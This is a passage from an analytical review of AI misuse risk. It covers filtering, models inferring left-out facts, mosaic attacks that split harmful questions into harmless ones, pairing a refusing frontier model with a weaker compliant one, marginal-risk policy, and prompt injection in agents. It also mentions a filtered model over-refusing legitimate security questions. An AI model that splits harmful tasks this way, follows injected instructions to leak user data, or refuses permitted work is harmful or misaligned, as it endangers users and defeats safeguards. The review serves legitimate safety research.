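Filtering still depends on recognising the dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues list cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles to filtering very large training sets. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to a known group of parameters, which the developer can then delete. Knowledge from unlabelled dangerous text tends to be stored in the same parameters, and in one experiment the method worked even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

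### Inferring what the training data left out

Even a perfect filter might not be enough if a model can work out a missing fact from hints in the documents that remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could do this with harmless facts. In one task, they invented code names for five cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between each coded city and known cities. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement revealed the coded city's identity.

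When the researchers asked the model which city a code name stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time. It could also often pick out a typical food of the city's country. The model did this without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning, so nobody could have spotted the inference by reading its output. Other tasks involved the bias of a coin and the definition of a mathematical function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both, though two models provide limited evidence about the effect of scale.

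The results were unreliable, especially for complicated functions. The training data also consisted entirely of relevant clues, whereas in a real training set such clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety.

Later work extended the finding. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites experiments in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky, although their training data contained no such description. However, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five models that the mechanism behind correct inferences also produces false ones, because models link ideas that occur together whether or not one causes the other. A model may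 therefore fill gaps in its knowledge of a dangerous procedure incorrectly, and a beginner may be unable to tell.

The filtering experiments offer some indirect evidence on whether models rebuild missing knowledge. If larger models were better at rebuilding it, filtering should work less well as models grow. *Shaping capabilities* found that filtering instead became more effective at larger scales. But its largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), and even those in *Deep Ignorance* are small by current standards. These experiments therefore can't rule out that a frontier model could rebuild the missing knowledge.

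### Do cyber and biology differ?

Filtering has succeeded in biology and medicine, while the clearest case of a dangerous ability arising from general skills comes from cyber security. O'Brien and colleagues offer a possible explanation for filtering's successes. They argue that it should work on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't require precise knowledge. Other studies have found that filtering for toxic content gives poor protection. Hacking ability is not such a tendency, but if it consists largely of coding and reasoning, its sources are also spread across the training data.

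*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compares biology and cyber security more directly. Its method marks hazardous documents with a special token during training instead of deleting them, so that the model learns to treat them differently. In biology, general Wikipedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. In cyber security, harmless knowledge lies closer to the hazardous material than it does in biology, and the model tended to refuse legitimate questions until the researchers added more than 4,000 harmless security documents.

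Mythos Preview's general improvements affected both its cyber and its weapons-related capabilities. Anthropic reported a striking leap in cyber capabilities. It also judged the model more capable than its predecessors at producing already known types of chemical and biological weapons, but "effectively similar" for its overall assessment of risk.

This is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. Anthropic's conclusion about weapons is a judgment of risk, which also depends on its safeguards and on obstacles outside the model, such as access to materials. Anthropic may also have filtered biology more heavily than security from its training data, which would explain part of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues list the company among several developers that have mentioned filtering harmful content without explaining in detail what they removed.

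Biological capabilities also depend to some extent on a combination of skills. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* measure factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues note that actual biological risk may also require other abilities, such as using tools and reasoning about images. Filtering training data can remove knowledge that is necessary for harm, but this doesn't show that the knowledge alone is enough to cause it.

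Filtering probably works better for biology than for cyber security, but the evidence for this difference is moderate at best. A direct test would filter security material from one model and dangerous biology from an otherwise identical one, then measure how well each completes whole tasks in its filtered field. None of these experiments did that. Experiments so far support filtering as one layer of protection against dangerous biological knowledge. There is less reason to expect it to work in cyber security without also damaging the coding skills that users want.

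## Harmful knowledge assembled from harmless answers

A person who asks a model several harmless questions can combine the answers to learn something the developer wanted to withhold. People who publish statistics or keep state secrets faced this problem long before language models.

### Private facts from public statistics

Suppose a company reports that the average salary in a team of ten is £40,000. One person leaves, and the company reports an average of £39,000 for the other nine. Neither figure alone reveals anyone's pay. But the first implies a total of £400,000 and the second a total of £351,000, so the person who left earned £49,000.

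Records can identify people even after their names are removed. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney showed that gender, date of birth and postal code, none of which identifies a person alone, together identify 87% of people in the United States. Sweeney found the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts by linking health records to public information.

Adding random errors to the statistics helps only if the errors are large enough. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that someone who collects enough slightly inaccurate statistics can reconstruct much of the data behind them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, adds a calculated amount of error so that the results barely depend on any one person's data. This makes the statistics less accurate but provably limits what readers can infer from them.

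### The mosaic theory in US secrecy law

US government agencies use a similar argument, called the mosaic theory, to withhold documents that look harmless. They argue that an adversary could piece together a secret from items that reveal nothing important on their own.

Courts still accept this reasoning. In the Seventh Circuit's *Brodsky v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), a former lawyer asked for FBI records about his work as an informant. The FBI found 564 pages and withheld 466 completely. He argued that it could have removed names, addresses and similar details and released the rest. The court sided with the FBI, partly because readers might deduce protected information by compiling what remained.

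David Pozen, then a law student, criticised the theory in the Yale Law Journal in December 2005. He considered it "essentially valid" but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could falsify, according to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Sum of Its Parts*, he said that an agency can always claim that some unknown adversary might use a document in some unknown way. The person requesting the document can't disprove this, and the claim could cover "pretty much anything", because people combine pieces of information all the time.

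In Pozen's most serious example, the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings without considering each one separately. In another case, a court examined the government's claim independently, found it too weak, and ordered the release of summary statistics about a type of FBI search warrant.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the theory as a description from the theory as a justification. Hardly anyone disputes that insignificant information can become significant in combination, but whether that justifies withholding a particular document is much more controversial. Similarly, the fact that harmless answers from an AI model can add up to something harmful doesn't establish which answers the model should refuse.

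Officials have also disagreed about whether a secret can consist entirely of non-secret parts. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a guide to US secrecy rules, defends a "keystone principle" that it can't. On this view, if unclassified documents together reveal a secret, at least one of them should have been classified. The guide argues that releasing one unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them does none either. This assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item, which is false when items do damage only in combination, as when mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas.

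The guide's practical argument is stronger. Classifying the official compilation protects nothing if an adversary can obtain all the separate items. Even so, a US executive order quoted by the Federation of American Scientists allowed officials to classify a compilation if it revealed a relationship that the separate items did not.

It is also hard to say when a collection becomes dangerous. The guide cites a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. The rule doesn't settle whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, is classified. In 1959, the US Atomic Energy Commission advised officials facing a similar problem with production records to classify enough individual records that nobody could assemble a revealing total from the rest. This is the same remedy as banning one member of every minimal unsafe set, and it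 has the same drawback of restricting items that are harmless alone.

### Why output filters cannot guarantee safety

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied the mosaic argument to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They note that Isaac Asimov had used a similar idea in fiction, where several robots forbidden to harm people each do something that seems innocent and together poison someone.

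Their argument concerns filters that check a model's text and replace anything forbidden with a refusal. It has three steps:

1. Harmful text can be built from permissible parts, together with a structure for joining them.
2. A user can request each part in a separate conversation, and the filter checks only one exchange at a time.
3. The filter can therefore ensure that each output is permissible, but it can't guarantee that the outputs are harmless together.

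In support of the first step, Glukhov and colleagues observe that any text can be broken down into letters, and a model that couldn't output letters would be useless. This decomposition doesn't help an attacker because, as they acknowledge, someone who knows how to order the letters already knows the text. The first step matters only if the parts contain something the user lacks and the user can work out how to join them. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the model itself might sometimes supply the structure needed to join them. Some dangerous information may have no harmless parts to ask for. If it is a single fact, any answer that states it is harmful by itself, and the keystone principle holds.

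The second step describes the way many filters work, but a developer can check several conversations together. Glukhov and colleagues say that broader checks would remain vulnerable to the same attack, though they don't prove it. A broader check could recognise some combinations, but it would miss anything the user had learned elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues also leave out methods that examine a model's internal processing instead of its text.

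The conclusion follows if the first two steps hold, but a guarantee is a very high standard. In the most extreme version of the argument, a filter allows only two outputs. The choice between them still conveys one bit of information, so enough exchanges could in principle convey any text. This assumes that the model can follow the necessary instructions and that no check on the user's requests blocks them. Glukhov and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with the task but thought later models might manage it.

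A filter can still prevent a lot of harm even if it can't guarantee safety. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, in which defenders control access and monitor users because they can't rule out every attack. They also describe a filter that would avoid the problem by allowing only inputs and outputs from an approved list. In principle, the developer could check every combination in advance, but there might be far too many, and the model would become little more than a lookup table.

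The paper also gives two reasons why a filter may fail on a single output. One is Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a forbidden way. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too.

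The other reason is that an innocent-looking text might be a coded version of a forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a filter must forbid a text if the user might know how to decode it into something harmful. They prove that such a filter must forbid either everything or nothing, since any text could be code for any other. The proof has the weakness that Pozen identified in the mosaic theory, because any text can look dangerous if an unknown reader might have an unknown code for it. A practical filter can instead take into account how likely such a code is.

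The 2023 argument therefore establishes that filters on single outputs can fail, but not how much an attacker would gain from harmless answers.

### Measuring what an attacker learns

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this gain. They distinguished two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output, for example through a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to learn something, whether or not any single output is forbidden, and can succeed to varying degrees.

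The proposed measure, impermissible information leakage, is:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before is the probability the attacker gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p_after is the probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, four changes in belief give these results:

| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm alone | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
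| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −0.22 |

In the first two rows, the attacker's belief in the correct answer becomes nine times stronger, so the logarithm alone is the same for both. But an attacker who is 90% sure of the correct answer is likely to act on it, while one who gives it a probability of 0.9% will almost certainly choose something else. Multiplying by p_after therefore gives more weight to the change that ends at 90%. The third row shows that an attacker who already half-believed the answer gains less.

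The weighting also means that some large errors lower the score only slightly. In the last row, an attacker goes from being 90% sure of the correct answer to largely rejecting it, but loses only 0.22. An attacker who made the first change on one question and the last change on eight others would still have a positive total, despite knowing far fewer correct answers. A positive average therefore doesn't prove that an attacker has become more accurate.

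### What the multiple-choice experiment found

The 2024 experiment used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that an automated safety filter had flagged as unsafe. These multiple-choice questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a collection designed as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, acted as attackers. They tried to answer each question with help from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, whose inputs and outputs passed through filters. In one condition, the small model asked the large one related questions that seemed harmless and combined the answers. In the other, it used PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. Each attack typically involved six exchanges. Average leakage, with standard errors, was:

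| Attacker and method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmless questions | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B, jailbreak | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless questions | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

For comparison, a belief that rises from about 0.31 to 0.9 scores 0.95. Harmless questions also triggered the filters less often than the jailbreak did. With Mistral, the filters flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per biology attack using harmless questions, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

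Harmless questions had the higher average in all four comparisons, but the difference for Mistral in chemistry was not statistically significant (p = 0.317). Mistral's result in biology was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.034), but would not be after a strict correction for making four comparisons. Both Llama results would remain significant after that correction.

All four scores for the harmless questions are several standard errors above zero, which suggests that the questions do reveal something. That matters more than whether they work better than one particular jailbreak. However, the baseline was the small model's immediate answer, so part of the gain may have come from working through the original question in steps. Having the small model answer its own subquestions would show how much the large model's knowledge contributed.

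Leakage also differs from uplift because it doesn't account for what the attacker could have found without the model, for example with a search engine. If a textbook contains the same harmless answers, leakage may be high while uplift is close to zero.

For the conference version of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on four large models with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cyber security questions. Harmless questions again produced more leakage than the jailbreak. The researchers also counted how often a wrong answer became right, to check that attackers were not just becoming more confident. That count leaves out right answers that became wrong, so it doesn't show whether overall accuracy improved.

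One of the four large models had undergone unlearning, which reduced its score on WMDP's biology questions from 82% to 44%, but the attack remained effective against it. The model may have kept enough ordinary biology knowledge for the attacker to reconstruct the missing answers, the kind of failure Barez and colleagues described. But the researchers lacked the computing resources to find the best unlearning settings, so a better-tuned version might have offered more protection.

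The attack worked best in biology. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that it did worse in chemistry partly because more of its questions ask for a single fact that can't be deduced from others. Many cybersecurity questions depend on details in their wording, such as a specific piece of code, that the attackers' subquestions often left out. These failures support the objection to the first step of the 2023 argument, since some harmful knowledge can't be split into harmless parts that are useful.

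### A limit on leakage and its cost

Glukhov and colleagues also define a standard for defences, which they call information censorship. A developer chooses a maximum leakage, ε, and a number of exchanges, k. A defence meets the standard for a harmful question if the expected leakage never exceeds ε, whichever k questions the attacker asks. This must hold for every starting belief in a set the developer specifies.

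Limiting each answer separately is easier but gives a weaker guarantee. If each answer can leak at most ε, k answers can leak at most kε in total, plus a term that depends on how the answers are related. When that term is zero, six answers with a limit of 0.1 each can leak at most 0.6.

The extra term is crucial in a true mosaic. Suppose the secret is the last digit of the sum of two randomly chosen digits. Either digit alone leaves all ten possible secrets equally likely, so each answer by itself leaks nothing. Learning both raises the attacker's belief in the correct digit from 0.1 to 1, a leakage of about 2.30. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the extra term could be zero if every answer follows from the single fact the attacker wants. Here, neither digit follows from the secret, so the term isn't zero. A limit on each answer therefore doesn't protect against a mosaic unless the developer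 also accounts for how the answers combine.

Glukhov and colleagues then prove a limit on how useful a model can be if it meets the standard:

usefulness ≤ ε + R + C

Usefulness is how much information one answer gives legitimate users about what they want to know. R is how uncertain someone who already knew the harmful answer would still be about a user's question. C is how much information the model's answer gives an attacker about permissible conclusions. The inequality holds for every harmful question and every assumed attacker, so the smallest value of R + C sets the limit.

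The proof divides the information in an answer into two parts. The first also informs the attacker, and contributes at most ε about harmful conclusions and C about permissible ones. The second informs the user about something the harmful answer wouldn't have settled, and is at most R.

For example, a nurse who asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous wants the same fact as a poisoner. Anyone who knew the poisoner's answer would also know the nurse's, so R is zero. Unless the model's answer makes the poisoner more confident of something harmless, the nurse can learn no more than ε. By contrast, knowing how to poison someone doesn't help a baker choose an oven temperature, so R is as large as the baker's whole uncertainty and the inequality allows a complete answer. The theorem proves a trade-off where legitimate and harmful knowledge overlap, but it doesn't show that every defence must make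 a model less useful for everything else.

One simple defence is for the model to give its normal answer with a fixed probability and otherwise return nothing. If the worst possible answer would leak 1.98 and the developer sets a limit of 0.1 per answer, the model can respond only about 5% of the time. Legitimate users then lose about 95% of the model's usefulness on every question where the developer uses this defence. A defence that could distinguish safe questions from risky ones would preserve more of that usefulness.

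The guarantees also rest on demanding assumptions. The developer must specify the harmful questions and the attackers' possible starting beliefs, then find the worst combination of questions an attacker could ask. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this gets harder as the number of possible combinations grows. Their proofs also treat the attacker's beliefs and the model's answers as parts of one consistent probability distribution, which in effect assumes that the attacker correctly judges how likely the model is to give each answer.

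### Do exam answers show an ability to cause harm?

The experiment measured whether attackers became more confident in the correct answers to exam-style questions. According to Glukhov and colleagues, domain experts did not consider WMDP's questions and answers explicitly dangerous. They treated the selected answers as forbidden because automated filters had flagged the questions.

The format also makes the attacker's job easier. Each question identifies what the attacker needs to know and lists the possible answers, so the attacker can ask about each one in turn. A real attacker would often have to work out which questions matter, without a list certain to include the right answer. The experiment therefore supplies much of the structure that a malicious user must already have for the 2023 argument to hold.

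O'Brien and colleagues found that test-takers can guess many of WMDP's biology answers from their length, so a correct choice may not reflect knowledge. This is a smaller problem for a measure of leakage than for a raw score, because the attacker has the same clue before and after questioning the model. But it is another reason not to treat success on the test as evidence of practical ability.

Even real knowledge of the correct answer may be only a small part of what a harmful task requires. The complete programs in the experiment by Jones and colleagues are closer to a harmful result than a multiple-choice answer. The WMDP experiments provide reasonably good evidence that harmless answers can convey information a filter is meant to block, but very little evidence about how often someone could use that information to cause serious harm.

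## Combining a capable model that refuses with a weaker one that does not

Some harmful tasks can't be split into harmless questions, because one part is harmful however it is worded. Someone whose only model refuses such requests is stuck at that part. If that part is easy, a weaker model that doesn't refuse can do it, and the first model is needed only for the parts that are difficult but harmless.

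Two models are complementary when one could do a harmful task but refuses, and the other is willing to try but not capable enough to succeed. The typical pair is a frontier model with strong refusal training and a weaker open-weight model. Jones and colleagues note that weaker models often have less refusal training.

Combining the two models helps only when a task's harmful parts can be separated from its hardest parts. If the harmful part is also the hardest, the capable model will refuse it and the weaker model will not be able to do it.

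### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker has, what the attacker can do and what counts as success. In the one that Jones and colleagues use, the attacker has a set of models, M. Sending a prompt x to a model m returns an output, o = m(x). A test r gives r(o) = 1 if the output is the harmful result the attacker wants, and r(o) = 0 if it is not. At turn n, the attacker looks at the record τ of all earlier models, prompts and outputs, then picks the next prompt and model:

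a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The attacker wins as soon as r(oₙ) = 1 and loses after N unsuccessful turns.

If M contains one model, this is ordinary misuse, which a component test examines. The attacker may lose with either of two models alone and still win with both, as in the three-point example. The definition also doesn't require every model to produce something harmful. The frontier model's outputs can all score 0 while the weaker model produces the output that scores 1.

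The attacker has to be limited in some way, since someone who can already write the harmful program could "win" with any model by asking it to copy the program. Jones and colleagues describe two situations where such a limit is realistic. In one, the attacker wants to automate the misuse and must choose a single strategy in advance, without stepping in to repair individual cases. In the other, the models are better at the task than any human, so the attacker couldn't produce the result alone. The experiments mostly concern automation, so they measure what a fixed strategy achieves across hundreds of tasks and give little evidence about what a skilled person could achieve by working patiently on one.

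### The flawed-code experiment

The main experiment, which produced the jump from 3% to 43%, used 300 tasks. These came from 100 problems at the level of an advanced programming class, each with three possible security flaws. The researchers paired each of three Claude 3 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from weakest to strongest) with each of five weaker open-weight models. Claude received only the harmless part of a task, and the weaker model did the rest.

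The researchers used two controls. In one, a single model received the whole task in one request. In the other, they split the task in the same way but gave both parts to the same model. The second control was needed to tell whether a gain came from the extra model or from working in two steps.

These are the success rates in per cent, with standard errors of up to about 3 points. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

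| Weaker model | Alone, whole task | Alone, split task | Split with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

The gains came from adding the second model, not from splitting the task. Splitting alone barely helped Llama 2 70B and made Mistral and Mixtral worse. Opus scored zero in both control conditions.

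That difference varies widely, and the best-known figure is the largest of the fifteen gains. Opus added an average of 17 points over the better of the two controls: 39 for Llama 2 70B, 25 for Mistral, 10 for Llama 2 7B, 6 for Mixtral and 4 for Llama 2 13B. Mixtral's 6-point gain could be due to chance, and when Haiku replaced Opus, Mixtral did slightly worse than it had alone.

The two controls also lead to different conclusions for Mixtral. Adding Opus raised the score by 15 points compared with Mixtral doing both parts of the split task, so Opus did help. But splitting the task had lowered Mixtral's score by 9 points, so an attacker who had Mixtral and cared only about results would have gained just 6 points or so by involving Opus.

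The spread also affects how well the experiment fits its title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The Llama pairs fit it well, since each model alone almost always failed. Mistral 7B was hardly safe to begin with, because it did the harmful task a quarter of the time without help, and adding Claude roughly doubled that rate. The experiment shows that safe models can form an unsafe pair, but it doesn't show that 43% is a typical result or that adding a frontier model generally multiplies the danger by thirteen.

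### Other tasks, and the trend with stronger models

In one of three further experiments, Jones and colleagues paired the image generator DALL-E 3, which blocks nudity, with the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5. For scenes that could not exist in reality, neither model alone succeeded more than 2% of the time, but the pair succeeded 30% of the time. The researchers judged these images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which system had produced each one, so this result doesn't depend on an AI judge.

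In another experiment, the weaker model also decided how to divide the work on 130 hacking tasks. Mixtral completed 11% of the tasks alone and 22% with Opus. Claude 3 Haiku, which refused less consistently here than the larger Claude models, completed 18% with Mixtral and 13% with Opus. A developer who tested Haiku only with stronger models would have missed that it was more dangerous when paired with Mixtral.

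The last experiment, on manipulative tweets, provides the weakest evidence. GPT-4 simulated the people being manipulated, using histories from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. The combination improved success by 5% against one simulated user and by 33% when the same tweets had to work on two.

The researchers expected the problem to grow as models improved, because success rose with the ability of both partners. The evidence for this trend is stronger for the weaker partner. With Opus, going from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 70B raised success on the flawed-code tasks from 4% to 43%, although Mistral 7B beat the larger Mixtral with every Claude model. Among the frontier models, Opus was the best partner for four of the five weaker models. But its advantage over Haiku was at most about 8 points and always less than two standard errors, so Haiku, the cheapest of the three Claude models,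 provided most of the benefit.

These results are now old. Jones and colleagues first released the work in 2024 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The tasks were synthetic. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems, and GPT-4 judged the code because expert grading of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers struggled to check the programs without help from a language model. Somebody would also have to get a flawed program into software that people use before it could do harm. The researchers did not try exhaustively to jailbreak the Claude models, so a good jailbreak might have beaten the combinations on some tasks.

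The basic effect has persisted with newer models. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that access to frontier models that refuse harmful requests made weaker models without safeguards more capable, though the gain varied widely between the weaker models.

### In what sense is a model that never misbehaves unsafe?

In the flawed-code experiment, most of the Llama pair's successful attacks would have failed without Claude 3 Opus. Opus did nothing wrong by writing sound programs for people who asked for them, and a human programmer who did the same would not expect to be blamed for what someone later did to the code.

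Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether a model is safe can't be judged from the model alone. Their example is phishing. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with only the page it links to being malicious. A model writing the email has no access to that page, so it could reliably refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

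Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so a blanket statement either way is unhelpful. The flawed-code results are compatible with this. Because Claude refused the whole task, the attacker had to rely on a weaker model, which failed more than half the time even in the best pair. The study didn't include a version of Opus without refusal training, so how much protection the refusal gave is unknown.

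Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish whether a model ever produces something harmful from how much more harm becomes possible because the model is available. Refusal training makes harmful outputs less likely, and Opus behaved almost perfectly. But the added harm depends on what else is available, so we cannot determine it by inspecting the model alone.

The second property may be too broad, because compilers, textbooks and search engines also make some harms easier, and few people call them unsafe. Jones and colleagues accept a version of this objection. Under their threat model, a system that could only explain things well might still enable misuse by simplifying complicated material for a weaker model, but the same skill helps developers find and fix bugs. They therefore want release decisions to weigh how much a capability adds to harm against how much it adds to everything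 else, rather than treat any added harm as enough reason not to release.

### Marginal risk depends on what is already there

Researchers call the second property marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk compared with some baseline. If R(S) is the risk from a set of available models S, the marginal risk of adding model m is R(S with m) − R(S).

When models are complementary, their individual values for this quantity can add up to more than their combined effect. If the success rate on the flawed-code tasks stands in for risk, adding Opus to a world that has only Llama 2 70B raises the rate from 3.3% to 42.7%, a contribution of 39.4 points. Adding Llama 2 70B to a world that has only Opus raises it from zero to 42.7%. The two contributions sum to 82.1 points, although the pair succeeds on only 42.7% of the tasks. Each model is responsible for nearly all of the result in the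 sense that removing it would eliminate most of the successes.

The order in which models are released also affects how much each one helps an attacker. The next table shows how many percentage points each of four models would have added to the best success rate available to an attacker under two hypothetical release orders. It covers only the single models and pairs that the study tested.

| Model | Order: Llama 2 13B, Opus, Llama 2 70B, Mistral | Order: Mistral, Llama 2 70B, Llama 2 13B, Opus |
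|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.0 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.0 | 24.3 |
| All four | 49.7 | 49.7 |

Both columns contain the same models, released in different orders. In the first order, Opus looks almost harmless on the day of its release. When Llama 2 70B is then released, the best attack's success rate rises from 4% to 43%, although Llama 2 70B manages only about 3% by itself. In the second order, the release of Llama 2 70B makes no difference.

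### Marginal risk in company policies and law

Several AI companies use marginal risk to decide how strict their safeguards should be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, reports that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models as a baseline. The reasoning is that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company does little to make the world safer by keeping its own safeguards strict.

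OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets conditions on such a step. The company would have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

According to Williams and colleagues, the reasoning also requires that bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold, citing Jones and colleagues. That work supports them only partly, because its large gains came from combining models of very unequal ability. Two equally capable models that both comply might add little to each other, unless they were good at different things. The evidence is stronger against a different argument, that a weak open-weight model is harmless because stronger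 models already exist. If the stronger models refuse harmful requests, a weak model that complies still gives bad actors something they lacked.

The choice of baseline creates another problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as 2023 technology, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It warns that with the second baseline, each model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Mistral's 7 points in the first column of the table are a small addition of this kind, made when the best attack already worked 43% of the time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls using existing models as the baseline a "slippery slope", especially for open-weight models.

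An old baseline doesn't account for combinations by itself, because a trial that gives people only the new model doesn't measure what they could do with a second one as well. The trial should keep the old baseline but give the people using the new model the other tools that attackers currently have.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly reflects this view, starting from the premise that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers' systems. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share is small, and its board and an oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. But the policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems matter relatively less because other systems already pose risks. When models complement each other, another company's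 release can instead increase Anthropic's contribution to the risk.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, excludes information from its definition of "catastrophic risk" if people could find it elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The law also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". The flawed-code experiment leaves open whether a model materially contributes when it writes the difficult but harmless half of a harmful program.

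Courts have faced similar problems. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some jurisdictions hold all of them liable. Causation is easier to show for complementary models, because the harm probably would not have happened if either model had been missing. Fault is harder to show, because the mine operators failed to protect the worker, while the frontier model's developer may have done everything that anyone asked of it.

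### Old models and new releases

A safety assessment can therefore go out of date when another company releases a model. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers must keep re-evaluating a model for as long as it is in use, because each new system can be combined with all the existing ones.

Current proposals differ on what should prompt a reassessment. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to repeat tests after a material change in a model's training, architecture, tools or manner of release. These are all changes to the developer's own product, so the arrival of Llama 2 70B in the first column of the table would not prompt new tests of Opus. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of open release, proposes broader triggers, including new open weights from abroad, a large fall in the cost of running models, and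 evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards.

A better open-weight model can make a refusing frontier model more dangerous because it can finish more of the tasks it is given, as Llama 2 70B did compared with the smaller Llamas. But an open-weight model that is nearly as good as the frontier model can do the work without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Where the gap is that small, the open-weight model alone accounts for most of the risk, and a combination adds little. The refusing model adds the most risk when it is far more capable than the willing one and the willing one is just good enough to use its help.

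When a new pair turns out to be dangerous, the company behind the closed model can restrict or withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall the open weights. The response is therefore left to the closed model's developer, even though its model has not changed and has never given a harmful answer.

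## Tools, add-ons and groups of agents

A single model can become part of a dangerous combination when its owner gives it one more permission, such as access to a mailbox, even if that permission is harmless in most other agents.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known example involves three permissions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison warned that an attacker can easily steal a user's data from an agent that has all of the following:

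- access to private data, such as emails or files
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world, such as sending a message or requesting a web page.

The danger arises because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from any others in that text. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, a technique that Willison named prompt injection. If the agent follows them, it can collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

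Removing any of the three permissions blocks the theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't reach the model, and without an outside channel the data can't leave. The three permissions therefore form a minimal unsafe set in the sense of Spera's theorem. The theft also requires the model's tendency to obey instructions in documents, but the set leaves this out because every current language model has it.

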